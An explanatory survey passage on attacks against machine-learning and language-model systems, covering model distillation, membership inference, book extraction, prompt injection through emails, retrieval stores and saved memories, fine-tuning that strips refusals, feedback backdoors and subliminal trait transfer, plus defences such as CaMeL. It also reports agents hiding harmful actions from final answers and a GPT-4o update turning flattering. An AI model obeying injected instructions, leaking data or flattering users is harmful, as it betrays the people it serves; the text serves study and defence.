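In model extraction, which can be an end in itself, an attacker queries a model and uses the answers to reconstruct it or train a copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first formal treatment, in 2016, which showed that a moderate number of queries was enough to closely copy linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues distinguished the aim of making a copy that performs as well as the original on ordinary inputs from that of making one that gives the same answers, including mistakes, even on unusual inputs. The second kind of copy is more useful for preparing an evasion attack.

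With language models, the usual method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation is an attack only when done without permission. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods under the same conditions. Each was used to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers from one with 70 billion, with a limit of 1,000 queries and access only to the text of the answers.

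The copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but this doesn't show how much the attack contributed, because the smaller model was already a working chatbot. Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the copies' wording matched the original's, on a scale where unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1. The closest match scored 0.349. An attacker can evidently copy some of a model's abilities without copying its style of writing. One method came within a tenth of a point of the highest test average but scored only 0.073 for similarity, probably because it kept only the final answers.

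More queries did not always help. When the limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000, one method's accuracy fell sharply, and two others produced text much less like the original's. Two detectors recognised a method that generated its own follow-up questions, but they could hardly tell the queries of a method that drew on existing datasets from ordinary traffic.

Real campaigns are far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a per-account limit would have to be strict to make much difference. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected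 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but three US agencies later made similar ones. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six named companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking any encryption or compromising a database.

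The agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which makes the answers less useful as training data. Here the defender tampers with the outputs, and an honest customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. Liu and colleagues found that methods of this kind worked against some attacks and had little effect on others. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure doesn't measure how good a model they could train on the data they still obtained.

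### Finding out what a model was trained on

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, and the attack usually relies on this. The attacker computes a score s(x), for instance from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of x, and guesses that x was in the training data if the score exceeds a threshold λ. Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

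*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. The best attacks reached an average AUC of only 0.68. One of these, also among the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, which helps separate passages the model has seen from passages that are merely repetitive.

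Some earlier benchmarks had used old Wikipedia articles as members and recent ones as non-members, so an attack could score well by detecting the date. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues matched the two groups for wording, and for quality and date where they could. They also rejected any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. They then trained a classifier to separate the groups from the text alone, without using the language model, and it did no better than chance. When they deliberately let the groups differ, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. High scores on a badly matched benchmark may therefore be poor evidence that an attack can detect membership.

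The risk appears to be greater after fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. An average can hide the risk to individuals, so the paper also reports that, on one dataset, the attack identified 19.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The attack needed a second, reference model, and the two studies used different models and data, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.826 is only a rough guide to the effect of fine-tuning.

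These attacks on language models also need more than the model's text output. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the loss or the token probabilities, which many chatbots do not show.

An attacker who wants the training data may need only the text that a model outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes giving four commercial models the opening of a book and trying to get them to continue it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two whole copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced text from books without a jailbreak. In most cases the models reproduced at least part of the first chapter, but in many cases they then diverged from the real text.

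The study tested few books, partly because of the cost, and doesn't conclude that Claude memorises more than the other models. Famous books also appear, in full or in quotations, on many web pages, so extracting them is weaker evidence that a private record occurring only once could be extracted. However, the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues showed that poisoned training data can make such a record easier to extract.

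Protecting the data during training does not prevent any of this. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues treat keeping data secret at that stage as an ordinary access-control problem. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that even when cryptography hides the training data from everyone involved, the finished model may reveal it to someone who only sends queries.

### Slowing a model down

In an energy-latency attack, the model's answer may be correct and reveal nothing secret. The attacker looks for an input that makes the model use as much time or energy as possible:

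x′ = the member of S(x) that maximises c(x′; θ)

where c is the cost of computing the answer. This is the same search as in an evasion attack, with cost in place of loss. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have developed such attacks for many tasks in vision and language.

Language models are an obvious target for slowing down a server because they produce their answers one token at a time. Suppose a server generates 10,000 tokens a second and an ordinary answer takes 200, so it can handle 50 requests a second. If a tenth of the requests come from an attacker and each produces an answer of 20,000 tokens, the average rises to 2,180 tokens and the server can handle fewer than five requests a second. Limiting every answer to 2,000 tokens would raise this to about 26, but would also cut short any longer answer that an honest user needed.

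Accuracy tests would not detect the attack. The attack violates availability, which Pauling and colleagues define broadly enough to include making a model inconveniently slow. Wrong answers can have a similar effect. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues give the example of images that make a self-driving car stop immediately, which could block a motorway.

### Are two goals enough?

A definition that covers only evasion and poisoning leaves out model extraction, membership inference, training data recovery and energy-latency attacks, even though an attacker can carry out all four by choosing inputs.

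There is a principled case for leaving out attacks that read a model's outputs, because they threaten its secrecy, while evasion and poisoning aim to make it behave incorrectly. Correct behaviour can even make secrecy harder to protect. A spam filter that never made a mistake would be immune to evasion but ideal for copying, because every answer would be a correct label for the copy to learn from. The defences also differ. Adversarial training does not stop anyone from collecting answers, and a limit on queries does not protect against poisoned documents. Goodfellow similarly treats adversarial examples as distinct from model theft and the recovery of sensitive training data.

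However, an input-only attacker is defined by what they can change, whatever their goal. Vassilev and colleagues list three objectives for attackers of predictive models, and the same query access can serve all three. Pauling and colleagues list four types of attack: evasion, poisoning, model stealing and inference. One attack can also lead to another. Goodfellow notes that someone who has stolen a model can use it to recover private training data or build better adversarial examples.

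The two-goal definition therefore reasonably marks out the study of induced errors, but it is only a convenient simplification as a list of what an input-only attacker might do, because it omits learning about the model from its outputs. This omission matters most when a defence relies on the attacker's ignorance. A company might test the 1,000-word filter only against spammers who don't know its scores and find that few get through. If the filter reports totals, a spammer can learn every score with 1,000 messages, and those test results no longer apply.

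## Language-model systems, where inputs, model and outputs feed one another

A spam filter receives a message and returns a verdict. Systems built on language models are often less tidy. Take an assistant that works for an office employee. It reads their email, searches the company's documents, keeps notes on their preferences and calls tools, which are ordinary programs for jobs such as sending a message or booking a meeting. A program around the model, known as a harness, assembles the model's input before each step:

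xₜ = (developer's instructions, user's request, retrieved documents, saved notes, results of earlier steps)

The model computes f(xₜ; θ). If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it and puts the result into the next input. Researchers call such a system an agent. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats to generative AI, argues that defences designed for systems that take an input and return an output do not transfer cleanly to agents.

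An outsider who emails the employee writes part of the input xₜ and nothing else. But if the model acts on that email, its output may be a saved note, an edited document or a sent message, any of which can become part of a later input.

### Instructions inside someone else's email

The prompt injections described earlier are also called indirect, because the attacker never addresses the model directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example that fits the office assistant. An email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of their inbox, the assistant reads these instructions and, if the attack works, follows them. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

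This is an evasion attack. The allowed set S(x) contains every input that differs from x only in the body of one email, and the attacker searches it for the one most likely to produce a particular tool call.

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and has to tell from the text which parts to obey. No simple rule is enough, because an email may contain instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow. For example, "Please send the revised budget by Friday" could be a real request from a manager or a stranger's attempt to trick the assistant into sending the budget.

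In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker. The attacker had no direct access to Copilot's outputs but could obtain one through the hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

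### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each participant controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and omit it from a summary.

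About 3% of some 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every failed experiment, so they understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

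Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. A real attacker would usually know less, but might also search better. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on an internal copy of the contest, compared with 13% for human participants.

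An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the model. In Anthropic's February 2026 results, as reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

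Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 mostly older or smaller models on long tasks at a command line and found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of the attacks while still completing 94.3% of the users' tasks. It often treated those instructions as a necessary step in the work, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the attack. When the team repeated successful attacks on several models in two commercial coding agents, only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack that works once may fail when repeated, even in the same program.

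Newer models do much better on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. However, the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a fixed collection of attacks is easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. Even a low failure rate matters because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If Astra's 0.21% failure rate applied to those emails, about two of the thousand assistants would follow the injected instructions.

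### Documents and notes that outlast the attack

The office assistant cannot fit all the company's documents into one input, so it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the k texts most similar to the question and adds them to the input. An attacker who can add a document to the store needs it to rank among those k texts and then to change the answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues, built each planted text from two parts. The first part resembled the expected question, or simply copied it, so that the system would retrieve the text. The second part supported a false answer. With five such texts for each target question in a store of about 2.7 million, a system based on Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. Those five texts made up only 0.0002% of the store, but the system retrieved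 just five texts at a time, so they could fill every place. The number of good documents competing for those places therefore matters more than the size of the store.

PaLM 2 is now an old model, but later attacks have needed less poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues describe Phantom, which uses a single document to pursue several different goals. In 2025 Baolei Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them, which suggests that the early figures partly reflect easy tests. None of the defences gave robust protection.

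Retrieval attacks are hard to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the model. The planted text changes none of the language model's parameters and has to appear in the input each time it affects an answer, so by that measure the attack is evasion. But if the model includes the document store, the attack is poisoning, as it would be for a nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier gives each new message the label of the most similar stored one, so its stored examples are its model, and adding a bad one is clearly poisoning. For cleaning up after an attack, it is more useful to classify by whether the parameters changed, because an operator can delete a document without retraining anything.

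Unlike documents, saved notes are written by the model itself. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant notes in ChatGPT's memory. In the Mac application, those notes made ChatGPT send the text of later conversations to an outside server, until OpenAI blocked those transmissions. The injection had to succeed only once, because the harness then supplied the attacker's text in every new conversation.

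In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying something similar for marketing. Their websites had buttons for summarising a page with an AI assistant, and the links behind the buttons also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but this count doesn't show how many of them changed the recommendations anyone received.

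Some agents keep one memory for all their users, which lets one user attack another. Shen Dong and colleagues (2025) planted records in such memories by sending ordinary queries. The agent worked through each query and stored its own answer as an example to follow later. When a victim asked a related question, the agent retrieved the planted example and copied its reasoning.

A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its input. Suppose the assistant sorts new mail after reading twenty old messages and the folders the employee chose for them. An attacker who wrote several of those messages can influence the pattern without choosing any folder, much as in clean-label poisoning. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere filled a prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The model followed the pattern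 more often as they included more examples. Learning from examples in this way resembles training, but the parameters stay the same and the effect ends with the input, so the attack counts as evasion.

### Inputs that become parameters

A company can adapt a model through a fine-tuning service by uploading examples, and the provider trains a private copy on them. If the office assistant's owner uploads old correspondence, an attacker who wrote some of those emails has contributed training data, which is ordinary data poisoning.

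The customer may be the attacker instead. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Providers can screen uploaded files for harmful text, but Danny Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that examples that each look harmless can have the same effect. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time.

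Vassilev and colleagues count access to a public fine-tuning service as model control. Strictly, the customer supplies only data, from which the provider's algorithm computes the parameters. But the limits on poisoning described earlier came mainly from having to outweigh clean examples, and a customer who writes all the data need not include any. The customer also doesn't deceive anyone who relies on the model. Such an attack is therefore closer to tampering with an open-weight model than to poisoning someone else's model.

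User feedback helps train a model that everyone shares. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the language model for answers that score well. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who supplies some of these comparisons and wants a secret word to switch off the model's refusals. The attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive the whole process. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. The two backdoors cause different behaviours, but the attacks also reach the language model differently. Corrupted comparisons affect it through the second model, while planted documents train the language model directly on text the attacker wrote.

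An ordinary user can exploit the rating buttons too. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Almog Hilel and colleagues asked a model to choose at random between two answers, one false, and gave a positive rating whenever it chose the false one. After training on these ratings, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood in other conversations. The attacker controlled only the prompt and the rating, but the prompt determined which output became a training example. The experiment used a research model, so it does not show how well the attack would work on a service that filters and pools ratings from many people.

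User ratings can damage a model even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that a new training signal based on users' ratings had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

### Outputs that come back as inputs

A prompt injected through an email can tell the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. Vassilev and colleagues note that such a prompt could spread like a computer worm. Each new victim's assistant receives only an email from someone the victim knows.

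If each deceived assistant writes to n others and each of those obeys with probability p, it produces np new victims on average, and the worm spreads if np is above 1. With 500 contacts and the 3.77% failure rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, np is about 19. With Astra's 0.21%, it is 1.05, barely above the threshold. These figures assume that every contact uses the same model, and that each assistant reads the message and is allowed to send email unsupervised. Real conditions would usually lower np, though an attacker who optimised the message might raise p.

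Agents also write to one another directly. OpenAI tested whether a model doing a browsing task would follow messages on a simulated board that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

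A model that judges another model's answers takes that model's output as its input. Maloyan attacked such judges with text that a search program repeatedly improved, and changed the verdict of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, up to 73.8% of the time. A vote among seven different models cut this to 19.3%. If the developer trains a model on the verdicts, an evasion attack on the judge is also a poisoning attack on the model being trained.

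When one model trains on text that another has written, it can pick up traits that the text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before.

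The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or a very closely related one. It also required training, since putting the same lists into a prompt did not transfer the preference.

Some algebra shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose both models start at θ₀ and the teacher's parameters then shift by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J describes how the output at θ₀ responds to each parameter. A student that takes one training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output moves by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of

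Δᵀ JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's shift, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. A student that starts elsewhere has a different J, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a single small step. It is only a partial explanation of the owl result, where the student took many steps and the teacher's preference came from a prompt and not from a change in its parameters.

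The researchers controlled the teacher, the filter and the student's training, as a developer would. An outside attacker would have to get text from a suitably related model into the student's training data, which the researchers did not attempt. Still, the result suggests that a company training a new assistant on an old one's outputs could pass on a planted behaviour even after removing every visible sign of it.

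Repeated training on generated text can degrade a model even without an attacker or a hidden trait. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2024. In a toy case, each round fits a bell curve to n samples, then draws n new samples from that curve for the next round. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, and rare values disappear first. For n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of its original value. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original data alongside the generated text avoided the collapse.

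### NIST's categories for generative AI

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues replace the six capabilities for attackers of predictive models with four: training data control, query access, resource control and model control. Resource control is the power to change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while running. This category distinguishes the person who emails the assistant from the person who types requests to it, which "testing data control" did not do.

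The generative taxonomy also adds a fourth objective, misuse enablement, to integrity, availability and privacy. It means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, as in a jailbreak. Indirect injection can serve the three older objectives. An email might make the assistant give a false summary, spend its time on a pointless task, or leak a file.

The table compares these categories with the distinction between evasion and poisoning. Where the taxonomy has no separate entry for a channel, the last column gives the closest match.

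| Channel | Who writes | What persists | Evasion, poisoning or neither | NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or web page | Any outsider | Only the effects of the model's actions | Evasion | Resource control |
| Retrieval store | Anyone who can add a document | The document | Evasion that persists | Resource control |
| Saved notes | The model, after reading the attacker's text | The note | Evasion that persists | Resource control or query access |
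| Examples in the prompt | Whoever supplied the examples | Nothing | Evasion | Resource control or query access |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer, or outsiders whose text the customer uploads | Parameters of the customer's copy | Poisoning by an outsider; neither if the customer is the attacker | Model control for the customer; training data control for an outsider |
| User feedback | Users and paid raters | Parameters of the shared model | Poisoning if deliberate | Training data control |
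| Messages between agents | Another model | Only the effects of the reader's actions | Evasion if an attacker caused the message | Resource control |
| Generated training text | Another model | Parameters | Poisoning if an attacker arranged it; otherwise neither | Training data control |

The NIST categories are based on the attacker's access, which helps an operator decide whom to keep out. They help less with repairs, because one category, resource control, covers both an email whose effect ends the same day and a document that misleads people for years. One attack can also span several rows. An email might make the assistant save a note, the note might change its answers, and the company might train its next model on those answers. Deleting the email would then not remove the note or reverse its effects on the answers and the new model.

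### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Nguyen and colleagues cut the average success rate of a set of especially effective injection attacks from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding explicit warnings to the model's instructions. Two separate models meant to detect unsafe text left the rate at about 44%. With the warnings, one model completed far more of its tasks, but another's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

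Since no such measure stops every attack, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed. The office assistant is dangerous because it reads strangers' mail, has access to private documents and can send messages. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three powers: handling untrusted input, accessing private data, and changing or sending things. An assistant that cannot send messages cannot forward the internal ones, even if an injection succeeds, but it also cannot answer routine mail while the employee is away.

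CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work more finely. If the employee asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email, one model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. Hidden text in the email may make this model return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step to the program. The system also records that the address came from an email, and can block the message or ask the employee before sending a confidential file there.

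CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the steps depend on the untrusted text and nobody can fix them in advance. It also does not stop an email from making a summary false, because a false summary requires no forbidden action.

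Maloyan combined several protections for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The main ones check each tool call against a list of what the session permits, sign it with a secret key, and run any code the agent writes in isolation. Across 847 scenarios, the average attack success rate fell from 53.7% to 12.4%, and the checks on tool calls added less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. The permissions matter more against injection, because a call can be correctly signed even if the model made it in response to malicious instructions in an email.

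Anthropic uses a classifier to inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them, and its coding product adds a second classifier to block dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through. But a message disguised well enough to pass the first check may also make the resulting action look reasonable to the second, in which case as many as one in ten could get through.

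A system can also ask the user before it does anything serious. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office tasks, a policy requiring confirmation cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, it cut them from 6.8% to 4.3% and left data leaks almost unchanged. These tasks used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions instead of a hostile email, so they are indirect evidence about injection. Confirmation also takes the user's time, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

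Saved notes need a similar limit. If the harness treats every note as the user's own wish, an old injection saved in a note has more authority than the original email had. The harness could record the source of each note and not accept notes from outside mail as authorisation for a tool call. The assistant would then have to ask again about some things it had correctly learned from the employee's correspondence, such as a client's new address.
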